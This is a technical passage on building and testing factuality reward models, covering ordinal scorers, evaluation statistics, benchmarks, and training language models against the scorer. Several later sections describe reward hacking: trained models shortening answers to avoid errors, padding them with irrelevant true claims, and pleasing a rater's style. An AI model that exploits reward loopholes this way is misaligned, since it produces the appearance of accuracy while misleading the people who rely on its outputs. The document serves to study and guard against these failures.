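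### Models that output grades directly

An ordinal reward model predicts how likely an output is to deserve each grade on a scale. *WildReward* trains such a model without any pairs. Peng and colleagues looked for signs of satisfaction in what users wrote after a chatbot's reply, and a language model sorted the replies into levels from 1 (rejection) to 4 (explicit satisfaction). This gave 186,000 labelled replies. The scorer learns the probability that the level $g$ is above 1, above 2 and above 3, and adds them up:

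$$f = 1 + P(g > 1) + P(g > 2) + P(g > 3).$$

With probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, the score is 2.7. Every reply has a label on the same scale, so an offset that raises all the scores for one prompt increases the loss. The levels also don't have to be evenly spaced.

The resulting model was better than conventional reward models at predicting whether users would react well to a reply. But it had no visible advantage in Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's pooled selection test, where its selected answers averaged 3.24, within the range of the six other models. Labels on a common scale remove the mathematical ambiguity, but they also have to measure the quality being graded. User satisfaction would be a poor label for factuality because users often can't tell that an answer is wrong.

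*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* describes a model that can learn from pairs alone and still outputs grades from 1 to 9. For each output the model gives a probability to every grade, and training maximises the probability that a grade drawn for the better output is higher than one drawn for the worse output:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r) = \sum_{s=1}^{9} p_c(s)\, P(s_r < s).$$

Here $p_c(s)$ is the probability that the better output $y_c$ gets grade $s$, and $s_r$ is the grade of the worse output $y_r$.

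Training on pairs doesn't fix the absolute level of the grades, even though the familiar scale makes them look absolute. Grades of 9 and 8 satisfy the objective perfectly, and so do grades of 2 and 1. Any absolute meaning the grades have comes from what the language model had already learned about what a 2 or a 9 means.

The researchers therefore added labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" and trained the model to score good outputs from 7 to 9, normal ones from 4 to 6 and bad ones from 1 to 3. In a test of a model with 32 billion parameters, the calibration error, which is the average difference between a model's confidence and how often it is right, fell from 10.6% to 5.2%. The effect on ordering was mixed. Pairwise accuracy on RewardBench fell from 91.3% to 88.9%, while accuracy on a benchmark of verifiable answers rose from 66.1% to 67.3%. The researchers blame labelling noise, since an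 AI model made most of the labels and people only corrected them.

This is a promising design for factuality because three coarse labels are much easier to assign than a score out of 100. A judge who has already checked two summaries for a comparison can mark each one as "no errors", "minor errors only" or "at least one serious error" in a few seconds. The method can mix labelled and unlabelled pairs.

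### Combining comparisons with ratings

A developer can also train one network on both comparisons and ratings. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, put two linear heads on the same language model. One learns from pairs with the logistic loss, and the other learns ratings of qualities such as correctness by minimising the squared error. The two datasets can have different prompts, so a developer can combine many cheap comparisons with a small rated collection. Training on pairs improves the features that both heads use, and the rating head produces the grades. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way outperformed a 70-billion-parameter baseline that used the same ratings.

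A developer can also train on comparisons first and on ratings afterwards. Hallaç and Oğul (2026), in *Pair2Score*, tested this on 3,911 essays by English learners, rated from 1 to 5 for grammar, vocabulary and syntax. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model to order pairs of essays and then to predict the ratings. They tried eight variants, which differed in the number of pairs, the length of the first stage and how the second stage reused the result. They trained the baseline on the ratings alone. They did five runs for each trait, testing each run on different essays.

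Training first on pairs beat the baseline in 11 of 15 runs, counting only the best variant in each run. The average gain was 0.012 in quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises large disagreements most and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. The baseline averaged about 0.65.

This is weak evidence, because the variant was chosen using the test results. If the pairs made no difference and all nine results were equally noisy and independent, the best of eight variants would beat the baseline in about 13 of 15 runs. Some variants gave identical results, which lowers that number somewhat. A developer has to choose one variant in advance, and none of the eight beat the baseline when averaged over the three traits. The best averaged 0.645, against 0.647 for the baseline. When each variant was averaged on each trait separately, only four of the 24 averages were above the baseline.

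A better order in the first stage didn't lead to better grades in the second. Across 120 runs, the correlation between pairwise accuracy and the final agreement with the ratings was 0.05. Stopping the first stage after one pass usually worked at least as well as training longer.

However, the experiment was a hard test for comparisons. Hallaç and Oğul made their pairs from the same ratings that the second stage used, so the pairs added no new information, and the baseline was trained on thousands of rated essays. Someone with 200 ratings and 10,000 human comparisons is in a very different position. Still, the results show that a scorer that ranks well may not grade well after a little extra training.

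### Which remedies need absolute labels

| Remedy | Absolute labels needed | Addresses the prompt offset? |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-prompt comparisons | None | Yes, if judges can make them reliably |
| Percentile cut-offs | None | No |
| Ordinal model trained on pairs alone | None | No |
| Error-free anchors | Texts that somebody has verified | Yes |
| Correct prompt averages | An average rating for each training prompt | Yes |
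| Increasing function fitted to ratings | A few hundred ratings | No |
| Ordinal model with quality labels | A coarse label for some or all outputs | Yes |
| Joint or two-stage training | A rated training set | Yes |

Only the first three work without absolute labels, and none of those can show whether a text is accurate enough to publish. Even a perfect order across all prompts doesn't set the cutoff for an acceptable text.

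The labels needn't be numerous or fine-grained. A developer who has built ladders already has verified texts and can add ties between them with no extra work. Judges who check outputs for comparisons can give each output one of three coarse labels at the same time. The developer can then set the cut-offs using a further 200 texts, each from a different prompt and checked claim by claim.

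## Testing the scorer and using it as a reward

During training, developers measure the scorer's accuracy on new prompts, but usually with the same kind of pairs it was trained on. A scorer trained on corruption ladders can do well on new ladders just by recognising edited text. The main test should therefore use real outputs from the models the scorer will judge, on new prompts and new sources. People who have looked up the facts should decide which output is more accurate.

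### Pairwise accuracy on real outputs

Suppose the scorer gives the better output the higher score in 320 of 400 pairs. The standard error of this 80% accuracy is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 400}$, or 2 percentage points, so the 95% margin of error is about 4 points. With 100 pairs, it would be about 8 points.

The formula assumes that the pairs are independent, which isn't true of pairs from the same prompt. If the scorer misreads an article, it will probably get several of that article's pairs wrong. The usual remedy is to bootstrap over prompts, which means drawing whole prompts at random with replacement, recomputing the accuracy, repeating this about 2,000 times, and taking the range containing the middle 95% of the results.

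*RadRef* (Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues, 2026) tested a metric that scores chest X-ray reports by comparing their claims with what a vision-language model detects in the image. The main test set had 50 X-rays with four reports each, and six radiologists had counted the errors in the reports. The metric ordered 73.1% of pairs correctly (95% interval 60.9% to 84.4%). It gave the two reports different scores in about 185 of the 300 pairs. If those pairs had been independent, the margin would have been about 6.5 points instead of 12. A developer who can collect 400 comparisons should therefore take each one from a different prompt.

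The 73.1% leaves out pairs with equal scores. Counting each tie as half right lowers it to 64.3%. The effect is larger for a variant of the metric based only on false findings. It ordered 86.7% of untied pairs correctly, more than any other metric in the comparison, but its Kendall's tau, which accounts for ties, was only 0.32. Grades made by applying cut-offs to a network's raw scores will often tie, even though the raw scores rarely do.

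Judges' mistakes also limit the result. If the scorer orders a share $a$ of pairs correctly, the judges are right about a share $q$, and their mistakes are independent, they agree on a share

$$aq + (1-a)(1-q).$$

With $q = 0.9$, agreement of 80% corresponds to a true accuracy of 87.5%, and even a perfect scorer would reach only 90% agreement. The judges' agreement with each other is a useful comparison to report. When Schwartz and colleagues asked two radiologists to mark the omissions in pairs of reports, the metric's ranking matched the radiologists' average at a tau of 0.295. The two radiologists matched each other at only 0.386, which makes the metric's result look less poor. However, if the scorer and the judges share a bias, such as favoring confident text, they will agree more often than they are right, and the correction will raise the accuracy estimate when it should lower it.

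To compare two scorers, a developer should run both on the same pairs and look only at the pairs where they disagree. If they disagree on 60 of 400 pairs, the better scorer must be right on at least 39 of the 60 to pass a sign test at the 5% level. That is a lead of 4.5 percentage points in accuracy over all 400 pairs, so a lead of one or two points on a test of this size could easily be due to chance.

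The two texts in each pair should also share a source. When Schwartz and colleagues pooled all the X-ray reports, the number of errors in a report correlated at 0.546 with its length, probably because complicated X-rays lead to long reports with more to get wrong. BLEU-4, which counts the word sequences that a report shares with a radiologist's version, ordered 45.1% of pairs correctly when both reports described the same X-ray, which is worse than chance, but 70.7% in the pooled data. Every metric that relies on a radiologist's report gained between 7 and 26 points from pooling.

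A factuality scorer could benefit in the same way from the fact that long summaries of complicated articles contain more mistakes. Also using its scores to select outputs across prompts would require a separate test, such as the pooled selection of Modrzejewski and Radzikowski.

### Accuracy by gap and type of error

A scorer with 80% accuracy overall can have 95% accuracy on pairs that differ by several errors and 65% on pairs that differ by one. The second figure matters more for a graded scorer. A developer can group the test pairs by the difference in their error counts, or by whether judges called one text "much" or "slightly" more accurate. Each group has to be large, since an accuracy of 80% on 50 pairs has a margin of error of 11 points.

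Accuracy can also vary greatly by type of error, so an overall figure can hide poor accuracy on one type. In the X-ray test, an established metric called RadFact ordered 72.6% of pairs correctly by total errors. Its accuracy was 76.9% when only false findings counted. When only omissions counted, it was 55.8%, which isn't significantly better than chance.

*Can We Trust the Judges?* describes BUMP, a ready-made test for news summaries. It contains 889 pairs in which people wrote a single error into a summary, and each error is labelled as one of seven types. If the pairs were divided evenly, each type would have 127 pairs and a margin of error of about 7 points. Pairs with one error can't test the judges' policy on severity, so that requires a separate group of pairs like Summaries C and D of the Aldery article.

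### Following a ladder downwards

A ladder is a series of versions of one text, each with one more error than the last, and it tests whether the score falls at every step. If the scorer ranks five versions correctly except for swapping two neighbours, one of the ten pairs is in the wrong order and Kendall's tau is 0.8 instead of 1.

*Can We Trust the Judges?* (whose September 2026 version reports experiments from a 2025 workshop paper) ran this test on existing factuality metrics. It used 100 questions people had typed into Google, each with an answer of a few sentences from Wikipedia. For each question, a language model wrote a faithful paraphrase of the answer, A0. A parser marked the names, quantities and other factual details in A0, and the language model ranked them by importance. The pipeline left out details already given in the question and divided most of the rest into four groups,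 each with a mix of important and minor details. Changing one more group each time produced versions A1 to A4. In an answer about American independence, for example, A1 moves the Declaration from 4 July to 5 August 1776, A2 also changes the year to 1781, and by A4 the answer says the colonies gained independence from Spain.

Two evaluators compared 80 of the altered answers with versions written by a human expert, without knowing which was which. They had no clear preference in 82.5% of cases, and in the rest they chose the pipeline's version somewhat more often.

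The study tested two kinds of metric, judges and pipelines. A judge is a language model that reads the answer and the reference answer and gives a score. A pipeline splits both answers into claims and compares the claims. One pipeline, RAGAS, uses GPT-4o-mini for both steps. In the other, an open language model splits the text and a small classifier decides whether one claim follows from another. The correlations are negative because scores should fall as the level of error rises.

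| Method | Language model | Kendall's tau | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGAS | GPT-4o-mini | −0.95 | −0.87 |
| Claims and classifier | Gemma 3, 12B | −0.96 | −0.82 |
| Claims and classifier | Llama 3.3, 70B | −0.94 | −0.83 |
| Judge | Llama 3.3, 70B | −0.86 | −0.74 |
| Judge | Phi 4, 14B | −0.81 | −0.74 |
| Judge | Gemma 3, 4B | −0.79 | −0.63 |
| Judge | Mistral Small 3.1, 24B | −0.76 | −0.71 |
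| Judge | Qwen 2.5, 7B | −0.72 | −0.63 |
| Judge | Prometheus 2, 7B | −0.70 | −0.62 |

Ignoring ties, a tau of −0.95 means that 97.5% of pairs are in the right order, and −0.70 means 85%. The pipelines had an advantage because they count altered claims, and the levels differ in how many claims were altered. The judges were fairly small open models, and current ones may well do better.

A scorer trained on ladders should match the pipelines on this test, and a lower figure would be a bad sign. A high figure is weaker evidence, because the scorer was trained on this kind of text. The test is harder if a different language model writes the edits and if they include types of error missing from the training ladders. Pearson correlation is less useful for a scorer that accounts for severity, since it is highest when every level lowers the score by the same amount.

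### Changes that should leave the score alone

A ladder shows that the score responds to errors, but not that it is unaffected by other changes to the text. *Can We Trust the Judges?* acknowledges this limitation in its own design. It cites work showing that appending an empty phrase such as "the document discusses" can raise the scores that specialised checkers, including MiniCheck, give a text.

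The harmless edits used in training can also test the scorer. A developer makes several paraphrases of each accurate text, measures how much their scores vary, and compares this with the average drop caused by one real error. Suppose one error lowers the score by 1 point, and paraphrasing shifts it by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. About 2% of accurate paraphrases will then score below the version with the error. If the standard deviation is 1 point, 16% will.

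*RewardBench 2* applies a similar standard in its Ties questions, which have many right answers (for example, "Name a colour of the rainbow"). A scorer does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and the gap between right and wrong answers is wider than the gap between the best-scored and worst-scored right answers.

Testing the effect of tone requires four versions of a text: true and hedged, true and assertive, false and hedged, and false and assertive. The most important comparison is between the true, hedged "The council appears to have voted on 12 March" and the false, assertive "The council definitively voted on 21 March", because crowd workers tend to miss errors in confident text. To test the effect of length, a developer can add true sentences from the source, then sentences with no content, and plot the score against the word count. The same benchmark paper mentions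 two public collections for these purposes, RM-Bench for style and length and reWordBench for paraphrases and typing errors.

The scorer may also favour answers from the model family it was built on. *RewardBench 2* compared how reward models ranked answers from eight language models to 977 prompts. Reward models built on Llama ranked Llama's answers higher than other reward models did, and the same held for Qwen and Tulu. The preference was slight, but it would distort a comparison between a developer's own model and a competitor's.

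Other changes should move the score a lot. Schwartz and colleagues re-scored every report against another patient's X-ray. The metric's agreement with the radiologists was 4.1 standard deviations higher with the right X-rays than with random ones, so the metric does use the image. A factuality scorer can be tested more precisely by changing the date in the Aldery article to 21 March and leaving the summaries alone. B should then score higher than A. If A still scores higher, the scorer is judging the summaries without using the article.

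A final useful test is to score an output that says almost nothing. On a subset of 150 X-rays, an empty report outscored a public generator's report between 1.0% and 90.7% of the time, depending on the metric, even though several of these metrics agreed similarly well with radiologists. A developer may never notice this problem when only ranking full-length drafts, but will when using the scores as a reward.

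### The factuality questions in RewardBench 2

Public benchmarks make it possible to compare the scorer with other people's. *RewardBench 2* has 475 factuality questions, each with one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones. The questions are previously unreleased and come from real conversations with chatbots. Nine widely used models wrote the answers, sometimes under an instruction to make subtle factual errors. GPT-4o labeled each answer accurate or inaccurate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate answer in each set of four, and the researchers discarded the roughly 30% of sets on which the two models disagreed.

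They also built versions of the test with only one kind of inaccurate answer. Reward models detected natural errors less reliably than errors written on request. The final set mixes the two because natural errors alone produced too few usable questions, and slightly more than half of its questions use requested errors. So even this benchmark somewhat overstates how well a scorer will do on ordinary outputs, and a test made only of ladders probably overstates it more.

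The scorer has to put the accurate answer first among four, so guessing gives 25%. These results are for models from 2025:

| Model | Type | Factuality |
|---|---|---|
| LMUnit, 72B | Language model as judge | 87.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | Reward model | 84.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Language model as judge | 82.7% |
| Benchmark authors' own, 70B | Reward model | 81.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Language model as judge | 75.5% |

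With 475 questions, the margin of error is about 3 points, so the top two are nearly tied. Beating three opponents at once is harder than beating one, so a score of 84.6% implies an average pairwise accuracy between 84.6% and 94.9%. The average is at the low end if every miss is a loss to all three opponents, and at the high end if every miss is a loss to only one.

A high average across the whole benchmark doesn't guarantee a high factuality score. The researchers trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on each of two collections of comparisons, Skywork and Tulu. Skywork gave the better overall average (70.5% against 69.4%) but a much lower factuality score (62.5% against 75.4%). Developers should therefore ignore the overall ranking and use the factuality column. Even that column has a bias, because two language models judged which answers were accurate, so a scorer that shares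 their misconceptions gets a higher score.

### Training a model against the scorer

So far the scorer has judged outputs that somebody else produced. Once it becomes a reward, the outputs start to depend on the scorer. The usual objective for training a language model $\pi$ is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[f(x, y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $y$ is an output that $\pi$ writes for prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a copy of the model from before training. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the copy's, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving.

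Many recent projects use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It samples several outputs for each prompt and makes those with above-average scores more likely. The weight of output $i$ in the update is

$$A_i = \frac{f_i - \bar f}{s},$$

where $\bar f$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for that prompt. Any constant added to all of a prompt's scores drops out, so the prompt offset, which causes so much trouble for cut-offs, does no harm here. But the division by $s$ gives scores of 2.01, 2.00, 2.00 and 1.99 exactly the same weights as 3, 2, 2 and 1. If the four outputs are equally accurate, the model learns from noise. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used a variant that leaves out the division.

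Choosing the draft with the highest score favors drafts that the scorer overrates. Suppose each score is the true accuracy plus an independent error of the same variance. The top score then overstates that draft's accuracy by an average of 0.7 standard deviations when there are four drafts, and 2.1 when there are 500. If the errors are random, the chosen draft still gets more accurate as the number of drafts grows, but its accuracy rises less than its score.

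Systematic errors are more dangerous. A scorer trained on pairs learns to rank only texts like those in its pairs, but using it as a reward moves the model towards whatever scores highest, even if no pair covered it. All the Aldery summaries have about the same length and number of claims, so their comparisons don't determine how any of them should rank against "A council held a vote", which contains no error and hardly any information. If the scorer happens to give such sentences high scores, thousands of updates will push the model towards writing them. Good accuracy on the 400 test pairs doesn't rule this out, since no test pair contains a sentence like this.

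Reward models that score well on a benchmark can still work poorly in training. Across 113 general reward models, *RewardBench 2* scores correlated at 0.87 with how well the models picked the best of 16 answers on seven other tasks, and the factuality questions had the strongest correlation of any subset. The scores were a weaker guide when *RewardBench 2* used 17 of the reward models to train an 8-billion-parameter language model. Among reward models from the same family as the language model and trained on similar prompts, all the decent ones worked about equally well. Some with higher benchmark scores worked much worse because they came from a different base model or had learned from different prompts. A factuality scorer used as a reward should therefore start from the same base model as the model it trains, and its comparisons should come from the same prompts.

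### Rewards that favour length, format or brevity

Those 17 reward models had learned from comparisons of general quality, not factuality. The factuality rewards that researchers have tested in training mostly come from checking claims or short answers rather than from pairwise training. The failures of these rewards are still relevant, because a scorer trained on comparisons labelled by a claim checker can learn to miss the same errors as the checker.

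In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce five methods for making language models more accurate. They could not fully reproduce any of the published results. They then trained the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with each method and tested it on two sets of short questions and two of long answers. Apart from one small gain and one artefact, no method significantly improved the model.

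The artefact came from FAITH, a method whose reward suits short questions with a known answer. The reward accepts any prediction that appears in the known answer, so shorter predictions are safer. After training, the model's biographies averaged 0.6 checkable claims, down from 27.6. Its share of supported claims was the highest of all, 37.4%, but its recall, measured against 20 supported claims, fell from 0.472 to 0.019. KnowRL, also designed for short questions, lengthened the biographies to 29.8 claims, while the share supported fell from 35.1% to 28.1%. Part of its reward depends on tags that the model never produced on open-ended prompts.

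FactGRPO, the study's name for the method of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, uses $S/(1+T)$ as its main reward term, where $S$ is the number of supported claims and $T$ the total. Adding 1 to the denominator prevents division by zero but also favours longer answers. An answer with 4 of 5 claims supported gets 0.67, and one with 40 of 50 gets 0.78, although both are 80% accurate. The term also credits supported claims that are irrelevant to the question. Amatya and colleagues found such claims in 36% of the trained model's biographies, and the average reward rose with the number of these claims. A separate relevance term was too weak to offset this.

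It is less clear whether training caused the padding. Removing irrelevant claims lowered the precision of the trained model's biographies by 4.1 points, but it lowered the untrained model's by 6.8. On more varied questions, the trained model had the larger drop, 15.3 points against 12.7. The rerun shows that the reward has a loophole, but it used only a tenth of the published amount of training, so a longer run would be needed to see how far a model exploits it.

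The verifier is another source of error. Two of the researchers checked 300 claims by hand. On the claims where they agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of those it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. A true claim without a matching web page counts as false, which steers a model towards well-documented facts. Using the person's Wikipedia article as evidence instead of a web search lowered precision by about 20 points and changed the ranking of the methods.

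One of their checks, which is easy to copy, was to score every model's answers with every method's reward. Only two of the five rewards gave the highest scores to the model trained with them, and one of those did so only because the other models' answers failed its format check. When a reward doesn't score its own model's answers highest, or does so for a trivial reason, higher scores in training are weak evidence of accuracy.

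### Graded or binary rewards

One response to such loopholes is to give up grades altogether. Chen, Asai and colleagues give an answer a reward of 1 if a language model finds no contradiction between the answer and retrieved web pages, and 0 otherwise. They argue that a graded reward pays for small stylistic changes that happen to please the checker, while a binary one pays only for getting everything right. They compared it with the share of claims that VeriScore supports, using Qwen3-8B:

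| Measure | Before training | Graded reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims in long answers | 61.9% | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| Wrong short answers | 60.6% | 42.3% | 27.6% |
| AlpacaEval (quality of chat answers) | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |
| Average of ten general benchmarks | 61.6 | 59.6 | 62.2 |

The binary reward made biographies shorter mainly by removing mistakes. The average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. On short questions, the model learned to say "I don't know", which counts as free of errors.

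The graded reward in this comparison had no term for relevance. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues tested several graded rewards on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and averaged the results over six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
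| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, little weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone, or precision and detail, produced the highest shares of supported claims but the least popular answers, because the models added true statements that had little to do with the question. Rewarding precision and relevance together lowered precision by 1.6 points and raised the win rate by 11 points, compared with rewarding precision alone. So grading doesn't have to cause the loss of chat quality that Chen, Asai and colleagues observed.

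Binary rewards can fail too. Chen, Asai and colleagues found that a model trained with a weak KL penalty ($\beta = 0.001$) gave very short, uninformative answers, and that raising $\beta$ to 0.003 stopped this. The incentive to say less is strong. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being right, an answer with 10 claims is free of errors 60% of the time, and one with 30 claims only 21%. Turning a graded reward into a binary one is not enough either. Giving a 1 whenever VeriScore exceeded 0.5 still lowered the quality of chat answers. A factuality rating from 0 to 10 also lowered it, because the model learned which styles the rater liked.

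In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) used both rewards as baselines for their own method, so they had little reason to favour either. They measured F1@K, which combines the share of claims that are supported with the number of supported claims, on five sets of long-form questions.

| Model | Before training | Graded reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
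| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

The two rewards never differ by more than 0.7 points, and on the smaller Qwen models neither helps. This partly contradicts Chen, Asai and colleagues, who reported large gains on the same two models, though with a measure that doesn't penalise saying less. F1@K doesn't measure the main advantages they found for the binary reward, which were on short questions and in chat quality.

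For long answers, neither binary nor graded rewards are clearly better, and including a relevance term seems to matter more than which one is used. Binary rewards have worked better for teaching a model to admit that it doesn't know. Graded rewards give more information when perfect answers are rare. If a model has a 5% chance of writing an error-free answer and GRPO samples eight answers per prompt, a binary reward gives all eight a zero on 66% of prompts, and the model learns nothing from those prompts. B, C and D would all get 0, so the model couldn't learn that B is better than C.

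A further reason to keep the scores graded when a scorer is trained on pairs is that the prompt offset makes them hard to convert to 0 or 1 but doesn't affect GRPO. The developer still has to add a relevance check, a KL penalty and some protection against short answers. Nobody has yet compared such a scorer with a binary reward on factuality.

### Fresh comparisons and other repairs

As the model changes, the comparisons used to train the scorer go out of date. The most direct remedy is to pause the model's training periodically, sample its current outputs, have people or several checkers compare them, and add these pairs to the scorer's training data. Some of the new pairs should be held out to test the scorer. If its accuracy was 80% on the original 400 pairs and is 65% on 100 new ones, the drop is nearly three standard errors, and the scorer needs retraining before the model's training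 continues.

There is little evidence for this remedy. FactAlign, one of the five methods that Amatya and colleagues tested, periodically collects new answers from the model under training and labels them with a claim checker. Its released model improved on the original by 2.7 points of F1@100. But Amatya and colleagues' own three-round version, which left out the general-purpose data used in the original recipe, ended 2.6 points below its baseline. Fresh labels evidently don't help much if the rest of the training data is wrong, or if the new labels repeat the checker's old mistakes.

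The final evaluation should use a measure the model wasn't trained against. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter judge to reward relevance during training, but GPT-4o to measure it in evaluation. For a factuality scorer, the equivalent is a set of outputs that people have checked claim by claim.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| High accuracy on ladders, much lower on real outputs | The scorer recognises edited text | Add harmless edits to the ladders and train on pairs of real outputs |
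| Good accuracy on wide gaps, near 50% on one-error pairs | Similar texts produce weak updates, or labels on close pairs are noisy | Give one-error ladder pairs more weight; use several judges for close pairs |
| Good results on pooled outputs, poor results within a prompt | The scorer has learned which prompts are difficult | Test and train on outputs for the same prompt |
| The order stays the same when the fact in the source changes | The scorer ignores the source | Add pairs with two versions of the source that reverse the order |
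| Confident false text beats hedged true text | Tone swayed the judges | Add expert-checked pairs and ties that differ in tone |
| Outputs get shorter during training | Fewer claims mean fewer errors | Strengthen the KL penalty; reward supported detail; compare short outputs with full ones |
| Outputs fill up with true but irrelevant claims | The reward counts every supported claim | Add a relevance check, and give detail little weight |
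| Outputs copy the source's wording | The scorer or its checkers favour shared wording | Add pairs with equal amounts of copying, including false near-copies |
| Most prompts give every output the same binary reward | Perfect outputs are very rare or very common | Use graded scores or choose prompts of medium difficulty |
| The score rises but human-checked accuracy doesn't | The model has moved away from the training pairs | Return to an earlier version of the model, collect fresh comparisons from it and retrain the scorer |
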